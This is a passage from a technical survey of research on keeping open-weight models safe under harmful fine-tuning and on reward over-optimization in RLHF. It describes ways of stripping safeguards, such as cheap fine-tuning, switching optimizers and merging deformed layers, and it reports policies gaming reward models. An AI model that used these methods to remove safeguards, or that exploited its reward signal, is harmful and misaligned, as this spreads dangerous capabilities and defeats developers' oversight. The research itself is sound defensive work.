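- *It works for some harms only.* Casper and colleagues find that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little against simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests, or for very narrow topics. It therefore can't replace the refusal defenses that *TamperBench* tested.
- *Results depend on how developers do it.* One version of filtering that researchers applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective.
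- *It discards useful text.* The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.
- *The model can read.* A model that knows nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when someone gave it a document containing the answer. Some unlearning methods prevented this in the released model, but fine-tuning undid them.

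The low cost of an attack is a problem for every method. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they say it is unclear how much this hinders attackers in practice.

### Stating a claim about durability

Qi and colleagues compare safeguards with safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, even though it doesn't guarantee that the safe can't be opened.

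A claim about a model can be just as specific. Suppose an attacker applies an attack a with random seed s to the released weights θ. Let H measure the harmfulness of the resulting model and M its general ability. For a class of attacks 𝒜, a total budget B, n seeds and a minimum useful ability m, the quantity to report is

$$h(B) = \max_{\substack{a \in \mathcal{A},\ s \le n \\ \text{total cost} \le B}} \big\{ H(a(\theta, s)) \;:\; M(a(\theta, s)) \ge m \big\}.$$

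This is the most harmful model that the attacker could produce within the budget and still find useful. The developer should report the same quantity for the undefended model. Each part of the formula corresponds to a mistake in the tests above.

The claim that a defense "resists fine-tuning" is too broad if the defense fails against low-rank fine-tuning. The claim should specify which parts of the model the attacker may change and what kinds of data are allowed. It should also cover attacks that someone designed after studying the defense, as Qi and colleagues did after noticing TAR's large gradients early in fine-tuning.

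Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness repeatedly as the attack continues, since a result at one length is weak evidence about a longer run. They borrow a check from earlier work on image attacks, which is to double the attack's length. If the attack becomes more successful, the first test was too short. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of compute, because the amount of text processed per step can vary widely. The compute budget should also include any search over settings, since trying 40 settings takes about 40 runs.

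The developer should repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. Three runs are enough to show that results vary, but an attack that succeeds one time in ten can easily fail in all three.

Developers need to report the model's retained ability both before and after the attack. If TAR's attacker had to match 90% of the undefended model's MMLU-Pro score (about 0.40), an attack that left the model near TAR's own 0.18 would not count as successful. TAR could then look like an excellent defense because it had already damaged the model. If the attacker has to match only the defended model's score, an attack that leaves the model nearly useless counts as successful. Reporting the released model's ability separately avoids both errors.

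A harmfulness score of 0.52 after an attack is hard to interpret without a reference score, which should come from the same model without the defense, under the same attacks. In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the undefended model scored 0.528, which showed that the defenses had achieved almost nothing.

The main tests differ in how much of this they specify:

| Test | Attacks | Length | Repeats | Ability | Undefended reference |
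|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, revised | 26 fine-tuning runs for biology | Mostly 500 steps | Three, averaged | Mainly before the attack | Same model |
| Qi and colleagues, on TAR | The developers' attacks and small variations | 1,000 steps | Five, with the full range | Several tests before the attack | Same model |
| Zloczower and colleagues | One attack at three learning rates | 3,375 steps | One | At 21 points during the attack | Same model, same attack |
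| *TamperBench* | Nine kinds of tampering | Set by the search | Best of 40 trials | At least 90% of the score before the attack | Same model, same search |

Even a thorough test finds only a lower bound on h(B), because the attacker may think of something the testers did not. The safe rating has the same weakness, but a 15-minute delay is still valuable against a burglar, who has to worry about an alarm or a guard. Someone with a downloaded model can work undisturbed on a private computer. Delaying that person by an hour achieves little unless the added cost or difficulty makes them give up.

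### One number for a whole attack

A full set of curves is hard to compare across many models. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a single score that takes account of the whole attack. At each step t, safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The *tamper resistance integral* multiplies the two and adds up the result over T steps:

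$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\, dt.$$

The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are effectively averages over the run. Multiplying safety by capability before averaging can give a different result from multiplying their averages. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, and perfectly capable but unsafe for the second. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, and their product is 0.25. The integral correctly gives 0, because the model is never safe and capable at once.

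Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models against four fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps, measuring each model every 100 steps. These were the scores for the models with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Score | Rank out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with latent adversarial training | 0.321 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, undefended | 0.316 | 5 |
| Llama 3 with representation rerouting | 0.297 | 6 |
| Llama 3 with TAR | 0.145 | 11 |

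Latent adversarial training's lead of 0.005 means very little. The undefended reference is Llama 3.1, while the defended models are all versions of Llama 3. Changing one ordinary training setting moved Llama 3.1's score by 0.022, and each test used only 100 questions.

TAR's last place is a clearer result, although its safety score is oddly high. It averaged 0.917 on safety, meaning it answered only 8.3% of the hazardous questions correctly, while guessing would get about 25%. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would do about as well as guessing, so TAR was probably failing to give valid answers at all, and the formula counts every failure as safety. Its capability score of 0.144 also suggests this, and was low enough to cancel the apparent safety advantage.

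The integral would also penalize a self-destructing defense such as CTRAP or SEAM for succeeding, because capability would drop during the attack and lower the score even though the attacker would have gained nothing. The score suits developers who want a model to remain both safe and useful while people modify it. To evaluate a self-destructing defense, they would need to look at the two curves separately.

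## Can resistance to fine-tuning be proved?

Testing can't rule out a stronger attack, so some researchers have tried to prove that harmful fine-tuning must be slow. They replace the simulated attacker with conditions on the shape of the loss surface, chosen so that gradient descent on harmful data makes little progress per step.

### The condition number

Consider a loss with two weights and a minimum at zero:

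$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_{\max} w_1^2 + \sigma_{\min} w_2^2\big).$$

The surface curves sharply along w₁ and gently along w₂. The ratio of the two curvatures, κ = σ_max/σ_min, is the *condition number*. For a network, σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian.

A gradient step of size η multiplies w₁ by 1 − ησ_max and w₂ by 1 − ησ_min. If η is above 2/σ_max, w₁ overshoots by more each time and diverges, so the steep direction limits the step size for both weights. With η = 1/σ_max, w₁ reaches zero in one step, but w₂ shrinks only by a factor of 1 − 1/κ. Cutting the remaining error 100-fold takes

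$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln(1 - 1/\kappa)}$$

steps, which is about 44 at κ = 10 and about 4,600 at κ = 1,000. A defender would like κ to be large for harmful data and small for everything else.

### Immunizing a linear model

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turn this into a definition. Their model has a linear feature extractor, a matrix θ that converts each input into features. The attacker leaves θ alone and trains a linear classifier on the features with a squared loss. The Hessian of the attacker's problem is then

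$$H(\theta) = \theta^\top K \theta,$$

where K is the covariance matrix of the attacker's inputs. The extractor is immunized if it makes κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, doesn't make κ larger for the desired task, and still performs well on the desired task.

Whether immunization is possible depends on how the two datasets differ. Suppose the desired data has curvatures of 100 and 1 along two input directions, and the harmful data has 1 and 100. Both have κ = 100. An extractor that stretches the second direction tenfold multiplies the curvature along it by 100. The desired task then has curvatures of 100 and 100 (κ = 1), and the harmful task has 1 and 10,000 (κ = 10,000). If the two datasets had the same covariance, every extractor would give them the same κ, and immunization would be impossible.

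The training method adds one penalty that raises κ for the harmful task and another that lowers it for the desired task. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either penalty alone moves κ in the right direction if the relevant extreme singular value is unique. They acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold when training combines both penalties with the ordinary loss.

On a house-price dataset, where the harmful task was to predict the sale price, the harmful task's κ rose about 19-fold and the desired task's κ fell by about the same factor, so the ratio between the two changes was 356. On ImageNet networks, where the harmful task was to recognize car models, its κ rose 2.4-fold for one architecture and 7.9-fold for another. In the quadratic example, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ, so a 2.4-fold increase is a weak defense. The first network's ImageNet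 accuracy also fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the second's rose by one percentage point.

The proofs cover a very restricted attacker. An attacker facing the linear house-price problem wouldn't need gradient descent, because a standard formula solves least squares directly.

### Why plateaus matter too

The standard convergence bound is an upper bound on the remaining error, so it guarantees that gradient descent will finish by a certain time but doesn't rule out its finishing earlier. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the earlier work in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*.

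In the two-weight example, let σ_max = 1 and σ_min = 0.001, so κ = 1,000, and start at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the loss is 0.5005. One step sets w₁ to zero and cuts the loss by 99.9%, to about 0.0005. The other weight still needs thousands of steps, but an attacker who only wants a low loss can stop after the first.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a *lower* bound on the loss that remains. Let L* be the lowest possible loss, and let r = (1 − 1/κ)³. For κ above 2 and a step size η between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max,

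$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L^* \;\ge\; r^{\,t+1}\big(L(\theta_0) - L^*\big) - c \sum_{i=0}^{t} r^{\,t-i}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2,$$

where c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²). (The published formula starts the sum at i = 1, but the recursion in the proof also needs the first gradient.) A large κ keeps the first term high. The second term subtracts the squared gradients along the way, so progress is provably slow only if those gradients are also small. The model has to sit on a plateau of the harmful loss. In the example above, the first gradient has length 1, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless.

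A small gradient could also mean that the model has already learned the harmful task. Under the theorem's assumptions, the remaining loss lies between ‖∇L‖²/(2σ_max) and ‖∇L‖²/(2σ_min). If the gradient has length 0.01, σ_max is 1 and σ_min is one millionth, that range runs from 0.00005 to 50, so the gradient alone barely narrows down the loss. The method relies on ordinary refusal training to keep the loss on the harmful task high.

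The theorem is still far from a guarantee for a language model, because it assumes a strongly convex loss and exact gradients over the full dataset. It also requires small gradients at every point along the attacker's fine-tuning path. Training can flatten the loss surface near the released weights, but the attacker's fine-tuning may soon move the weights out of that region.

### BECON

BECON, the method in the same paper, minimizes

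$$L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k \|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \|g_k\|^2.$$

The plateau term is close to Booster's penalty on one simulated harmful step, but gives extra weight to the examples that the step changes most.

The last two terms are a proxy for κ, which takes too much computation to calculate for a language model. BECON splits each harmful batch into small groups, computes a gradient g_k for each, and uses these gradients to build an approximation to the Hessian. In that approximation, the largest squared length of any g_k is a lower bound on the top curvature (up to a constant), and the smallest is an upper bound on the lowest nonzero curvature. Widening the gap between the two lengths therefore raises κ. But a batch of 16 examples in groups of four gives only four gradients, so the approximation covers at most four directions in a model with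 millions of trainable weights. The direct evidence that κ rises comes from a single module of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

In the main test, users fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. The model gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time without a special defense, 20.1% with only the condition-number terms, 10.4% with only the plateau term and 3.7% with both. Booster's rate was 9.1%. When the harmless data was film-review sentiment instead, the condition-number terms alone reduced the rate from 36.3% to 12.5%, and full BECON reduced it to 11.2%. The earlier condition-number method, adapted to language models, didn't help on any of the three datasets.

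An attacker who downloads the model can train it on harmful data alone and for longer. The table shows the share of harmful answers after such attacks, and each entry comes from a single run.

| Passes through the data | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 24.3% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 51.9% | 52.5% |

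BECON delays the attack but eventually fails, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Booster performs about as well, although it has no theorem about curvature to support it.

RepNoise appears to win at 20 passes, and it also won at one of the learning rates tested. The researchers reran both methods in those two settings with three random seeds:

| Setting | Method | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
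| 20 passes | RepNoise | 15.7%, 44.4%, 36.9% | 32.3% |
| 20 passes | BECON | 27.5%, 24.6%, 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Chosen learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6%, 46.2%, 42.2% | 32.7% |
| Chosen learning rate | BECON | 34.3%, 33.1%, 32.9% | 33.4% |

Both of RepNoise's good results came from the first seed. The two methods' means are close in the second setting, but the worst run matters more to a developer than the mean, and RepNoise's worst run was 12 to 17 points higher than BECON's in both settings.

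BECON took 5.7 hours to train, about twice as long as TAR or RepNoise, but used less memory. It left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged but lowered scores on two common-sense and science tests by about four points each.

### Changing the optimizer

A proof about gradient descent applies only to that method, and the attacker can choose another. In the two-weight example with κ = 1,000, gradient descent with a fixed step size needs about 4,600 steps. With well-tuned momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, the number of steps grows with the square root of κ and is on the order of 100. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction and finishes in one step. Even plain gradient descent can finish in two steps if the first has size 1/σ_max and the second has size 1/σ_min.

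Plateaus have a similar weakness. Dividing a loss by 1,000 makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller and slows gradient descent by the same factor. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, scales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the division would hardly slow it. BECON's experiments used a version of Adam, which its theorem doesn't cover.

These shortcuts don't all carry over to networks. The full Hessian of a large model is too big to store, so practical methods approximate it, often by keeping only its diagonal. The diagonal is enough in the example because the steep and shallow directions line up with the two weights. Rotating the surface by 45 degrees would make both diagonal entries equal, so a diagonal method would have no difference in curvature to correct.

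### Spectral deformation

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to slow fine-tuning across many optimizers, and then show how to undo the slowdown. Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.

Spectral deformation (SpecDef) changes how a model represents a function without changing the function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight of 1. The defender replaces that weight with the product ab, where a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. The output is the same, but a small change to b has 1,000 times the effect of the same change to the original weight. For a squared loss and an input of 1, the curvature along b is a² = 1,000,000, compared with 1 before, so stable gradient steps have to be about a million times smaller. If a is large enough, the steps are too small for the model to learn anything.

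In a network, SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α and inserts layers that cancel the change. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector. Some blocks of the Hessian have the form ABC, where B is a weight matrix, and Rosati and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; q\,\sigma_1(B).$$

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. The factor q is the product of one singular value of A, one of C, and two cosines that measure how well the three matrices align. Increasing σ₁(B) therefore raises the top curvature, unless q is zero.

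This proves that the surface gets steeper, which is weaker than proving that every attack gets slower. The paper's formulas for the number of steps come from upper bounds, like the one Nguyen and colleagues criticize.

The experiments are more convincing. The researchers removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B and then tried to restore it, stopping when accuracy passed 60% or perplexity doubled. With α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates broke the model within ten steps. Before the attack, scores on general tests barely changed, even with far larger α. Three optimizers that use curvature or similar information also failed once α was large enough.

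A deformation that is too small can help the attacker. In one test of harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model took 293 steps to reach the target harmfulness score. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after 33 steps on average, with an average score above the target, although at least one run had diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up training unless the steps become so large that training diverges.

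SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people download a model's weights. Its developers suggest using it to prevent accidental damage to safeguards. They don't claim it stops a determined attacker, who could multiply each deformed layer by its canceling layer.

### The limits theorem

A cleverer defender might hide the deformation so that there is no obvious pair of layers to merge. Rosati and colleagues therefore ask what any defense of this general kind could achieve. They consider a defender who keeps the model's outputs nearly the same and slows training by raising the top curvature as far as necessary. The theory makes these assumptions:

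- The model is a chain of weight matrices and fixed activation functions.
- The inputs are bounded, and the activation functions and their first two derivatives don't amplify anything by much.
- The attacker has the full weights but can't afford to train a model from scratch or distill this one, meaning train another model to copy its outputs.

The first result is that only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Each block of the Hessian is built from weights, inputs and derivatives of activation functions. The assumptions bound the inputs and derivatives, so a defender who wants arbitrarily high curvature has to give the weight matrices large singular values.

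The second result shows that an attacker can remove the large singular values by adding layers. If M is the largest singular value in any of the n weight matrices, the attacker can reduce the largest one to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers. The proof splits each matrix into a product of k matrices that share the stretching equally. For example, a stretch of 1,000,000 becomes six stretches of 10, and a stretch of 1,000,000,000 becomes nine. The attacker therefore needs only three more layers per matrix when the defender makes the stretch a thousand times larger.

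The theorem, however, limits each matrix separately, while the curvature depends on their product. In the example with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, splitting a into three factors of 10 leaves the curvature along b at 1,000,000, because the three factors still multiply to 1,000. The paper's proof that the attack lowers curvature treats the other matrices in each Hessian block as fixed, but those matrices include the layers the attack adds. Merging a and b would restore the original curvature, so SpecDef is still insecure. But the evidence that the attack restores fast training against every such defense is partly experimental.

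Those experiments support it. After the researchers deformed one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of a billion, adding three layers was enough to make the attack work again. They also deformed every layer of a much smaller model, which grew from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Undoing the strongest deformation brought it to about 5 billion parameters and raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The larger model and slower training would inconvenience an attacker with a small computer but would be a minor expense for one with a data center.

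### What the theorem leaves open

The paper says at one point that its attack applies to any open-weight defense that maximizes the time needed to learn a harmful task, but its appendix supports a narrower claim. In measurements reported there, the weight matrices of models defended with TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods had singular values much like those of the undefended model. These defenses don't work by raising the top curvature, so the theorem doesn't rule them out as a class.

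Existing defenses may depend on directions in which the harmful loss is unusually flat. Researchers tested this with an attack that uses a mild deformation to make those directions steeper. In one setting, RepNoise had resisted for 510 steps, but with the deformation the attack reached its target in 26. This is evidence against the existing defenses, but it doesn't prove that every defense based on flatness must fail. BECON also aims for a plateau, and nobody has reported testing it against this attack.

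The theorem also doesn't cover filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data, because filtering changes what the model knows. The same study attacked a strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, and in the fastest setting the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions passed 60% after about 126 steps. Its developers had reported resistance to thousands of steps, although the two tests may not have used comparable training data.

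Rosati and colleagues list several other routes for future work but don't build or test any of them. Hardware attestation would let a chip prove that it is running approved software. Functional encryption would let a user compute a permitted function of encrypted data without seeing the rest. Model compilation could mean distributing a model in a form that runs but is hard to modify. The last route is to change the model's architecture. The first three would give users less access than ordinary weights do, and a user who can still collect the model's answers may be able to distill it.

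### The attacker's total cost

None of these papers proves that an attack must cost nearly as much in total as training from scratch. Zheng and colleagues analyze the steps of one kind of training on a linear model. Nguyen and colleagues analyze the loss that remains after a given number of gradient steps, and Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can train from scratch.

An attacker with enough money and data can always train a model from scratch, so no defense can impose a higher cost than that. To show that a defense reaches this limit, a developer would have to rule out every cheaper procedure that starts from the released weights, including optimizers nobody has invented. Henderson and colleagues' definition of task blocking sets a similar standard, but only for procedures within an attacker's budget. Cryptographers face the same difficulty, and usually deal with it by assuming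 that certain mathematical problems are hard and proving that breaking the code would solve one of them. The proofs about fine-tuning have no such step, since a high condition number makes a problem hard for particular algorithms and can disappear when someone rewrites the same model in different coordinates.

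## Training a reward model and a policy together

Learning from human feedback is a nested problem without an attacker, because the inner problem is to train a policy to score well with a learned reward model. Training can teach the policy to give answers that the reward model overrates, since these score highly too, and the company then releases that policy.

### Why a fixed reward stops working

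A reward model is most reliable on answers like those that people compared to create its training data. As the policy trains, its answers differ more and more from that data. The learned reward may keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimization. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2023 using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. Optimizing a weaker reward model eventually lowered the gold score. The same happened when they didn't train the policy and used the weaker model only to pick the best of many answers.

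A reward model can fit the existing comparisons well and still have this problem, because the fit shows little about answers that people never compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the problem as decision-making with a misspecified model. The resulting answers are typically repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that its policy often began replies with "Okay". In the first experiments, the policy wrote only one reply per conversation, so the repetition never appeared in the reward model's input. The researchers then trained on whole conversations, so that the input included the policy's earlier replies, but the reward model was still easy to game and the policy exploited the same patterns. Adding penalties that changed during training kept scores high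 on a separate evaluation.

### How strongly the policy reacts to the reward

Developers usually limit over-optimization with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt q and a reward r, the inner problem is

$$\pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(q,a)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

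The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can give any probability to any answer, the solution is

$$\pi_r(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, \exp\!\big(r(q,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(q)},$$

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two answers and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the reward favors one of them by a gap Δ, the trained policy gives that answer with probability

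$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\beta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\Delta} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}.$$

When the reward gap between two answers is 1, the probability p that the policy gives the higher-scoring answer is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. At a tie, the sensitivity of p to the gap is 1/(4β), which is 0.25 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 0.1. If the two answers are equally good but the reward model wrongly favors one by 0.1, the policy gives that answer 52.5% of the time at β = 1 and 73% at β = 0.1.

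The hypergradient contains the same factor because it includes how the policy responds to the reward. The formula that Yang and colleagues derived for tasks with many steps also has the regularization strength in the denominator. But the response vanishes once the policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer. At a gap of 1, the sensitivity is 0.20 with β = 1 and only 0.0005 with β = 0.1. Weak regularization therefore produces outer gradients that are very large near ties and close to zero elsewhere.

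Errors on rare answers can be worse. Suppose the reference policy gives a strange answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else. A dataset of 100,000 answers probably doesn't contain it, so nobody has corrected the score. The trained policy gives this answer about 7 times in a million at β = 1, but 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1.

The outer problem can sometimes compensate for weak regularization by choosing a smaller reward. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution for a case where the outer problem chooses a reward so that the trained model fits a dataset. In one dimension, with data of variance s² and a reward of −u times the squared error, the best u is λ/(2s²), where λ is the weight on a bonus for randomness. Halving λ therefore halves the best u. A reward fitted to human comparisons can't be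 scaled down as freely, because the comparisons also fix the size of the reward gaps. In the standard model of preferences, a gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time.

### Fitting the reward to the policy's own answers

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, pointed out a mistake in the usual procedure. Developers may repeatedly train a policy, collect new comparisons of its outputs and refit the reward, but when they refit it they treat the comparisons as fixed data, although the compared outputs depend on the reward. With φ for the reward model's weights and π_φ for the best policy under that reward, the outer problem is

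$$\min_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a,b \sim \pi_\varphi}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\varphi(q, a^{+}) - r_\varphi(q, a^{-})\big)\Big].$$

Here a⁺ is the answer a person prefers, a⁻ is the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The inner problem is policy training, as above, but *PARL* leaves out the KL penalty.

The gradient of this outer loss includes a term for how the policy changes with the reward, but the usual procedure omits that term. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate this term by training the policy for K steps and then applying implicit differentiation. Their convergence proof assumes that each reward has a unique best policy and that the developer can compute all gradients and second derivatives exactly.

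The experiments used simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program with access to the true reward stood in for the human and was programmed to make some mistakes. The method needed up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE, an earlier method that alternates between the two models without the extra term. After half a million steps, the robot trained with the new method opened the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck.

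Shen and colleagues avoid second derivatives with a penalty method. Their *value penalty* is the amount of reward the current policy falls short of the best possible policy. For the reward model, its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best policy}}\big[\nabla_\varphi r_\varphi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\big[\nabla_\varphi r_\varphi\big].$$

A step that lowers the penalty therefore lowers the scores of outputs a fully optimized policy would produce and raises the scores of the current policy's outputs. This partly discourages exploitable rewards, but the effect disappears once the two policies match.

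They also define a *Bellman penalty* based on the long-run value of each action. If this penalty is at most ε and the regularization has strength τ, the policy's squared distance from the best one is at most ε/τ. Making the regularization 100 times weaker raises the bound on the distance tenfold.

Shen and colleagues compared their penalty method on three Atari games with the original 2017 algorithm for deep learning from human preferences, again using labels computed from the true score. On Seaquest the two methods finished with about the same score, but the older algorithm was less stable. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man the penalty method scored higher and came close to a policy trained on the true score. These experiments and those in *PARL* show that accounting for the policy's response can help, but labels computed from the true score are much more accurate than the judgments of a person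 reading long answers.

For language models, developers can sometimes remove the inner problem altogether. The formula for the best policy can be turned around to give

$$r(q,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q),$$

and log Z(q) cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this into the outer loss leaves a single problem in the policy alone. If the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, the result is DPO. If they come from the current policy, the problem is still bilevel preference learning in another form, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows. The equivalence requires a policy that can represent the ideal solution for every reward, which a real network may not be able to do. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) adds explicit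 error terms for this limitation.

In the on-policy version, a less accurate reward can have a lower loss. One part of the gradient improves predictions, and another makes the policy less likely to produce pairs with a high prediction loss. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 99% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and let β = 1. With the correct gap, the policy gives A 99% of the time. Almost every pair then consists of two copies of A, so the person chooses at random and the average loss is 0.68, close to the ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of pure guessing. With a gap of 1.2, the reward understates people's preference and the policy gives B 23% of the time. But the loss falls to 0.54, because more pairs contain both answers and the person's choice between them is easier to predict.

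A developer who minimized the outer loss exactly would therefore choose a worse reward and a worse policy. Discarding identical pairs fixes this example, but not one with many different answers of equal quality. The same part of the gradient can also help by steering the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Whether it helps more than it hurts has to be tested, and the robot experiments are only mild evidence that it does.

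### Learning from demonstrations and preferences together

Companies usually have human-written answers as well as comparisons. They fine-tune on the written answers first, fit a reward to the comparisons next, and train the policy last. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, combine the stages by solving

$$\max_{\varphi} \; w \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{written}}\big[\log \pi_\varphi(a \mid q)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{compared}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\varphi(q,a^{+}) - r_\varphi(q,a^{-})\big)\Big],$$

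where π_φ is again the best policy for the reward and w sets the weight on the demonstrations. If w = 0, the problem splits in two. The comparisons are a fixed dataset, so the developer can fit the reward once and train the policy afterwards, which is ordinary learning from human feedback. The demonstrations make the problem nested because their likelihood depends on the policy.

Each gradient update on the demonstration term raises the reward of human-written answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model, its answers no longer resemble the demonstrations, and the update lowers their reward. This correction needs no new human labels, but it penalizes good answers that differ from what people wrote.

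Li and colleagues show why the order of the stages can matter when one dataset is small. Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrations give answer A and 40 give answer B, and people prefer A in nine of ten comparisons. The usual procedure, with β = 1, multiplies odds of 60 to 40 by odds of 9 to 1, so the policy gives A 93% of the time. The joint method pools the counts and gives A (60 + 9)/(100 + 10) ≈ 63% of the time, so the ten noisy comparisons have much less influence. But pooling makes sense only if both datasets measure the same thing. People may write answer B fairly often and still agree that A is better, in which case 93% is closer to what they want.

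In experiments on conversation models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the joint method scored higher than the usual procedure and stayed closer to the starting model. It also did better on standard benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model. In simulated robot tasks with good demonstrations and mediocre comparisons, the joint method improved on a policy that only copied the demonstrations, but the usual procedure did not. The conversation scores came from another reward model, which may have the same blind spots as the one used in training.

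### Training the reward against exploits

A more cautious approach is to assume the worst about anything the comparisons leave open. Let 𝓡 be the set of rewards that fit the human data about equally well. The developer looks for a policy that does well even under the least favorable of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(q,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(q,a)\big].$$

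Subtracting the reference policy's score is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Keeping the reference policy gives a value of 0, so an exact solution is never worse than that policy if people's true preferences correspond to some reward in 𝓡. If they don't, the guarantee fails, just as a guarantee from adversarial training fails for attacks outside the threat set. Solving this problem exactly over neural networks is also impractical.

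Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for bad answers instead of bad rewards. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to exploit a reward model r₁, with the help of another reward model r₂. The exploiting policy gets a reward of

$$r_1(q,a) - \lambda \, r_2(q,a)$$

if r₁ scores the answer above the average for an ordinary policy, and a large penalty otherwise. With λ around 10, the policy looks mainly for answers that r₂ rates very badly and r₁ still rates as better than average. When the two models had equal weight, the attack's success rate fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

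The researchers attacked three of the best public reward models. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced each answer, judged 50 samples per method. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer and the people preferred the ordinary one. The table compares Adv-RM with training a policy on the reward model for three times the length that gave the best results.

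| Reward model | Adv-RM succeeds | Long training succeeds | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Has no punctuation |

Long training often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A deliberate search therefore finds reward model errors that ordinary training might not reach for some time.

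Adv-RM then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, with the ordinary answer marked as better, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one, and were also more stable than policies trained on the average of several reward models. In the test with a simulated gold reward, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. Adv-RM mostly delays over-optimization, which is useful to a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training.

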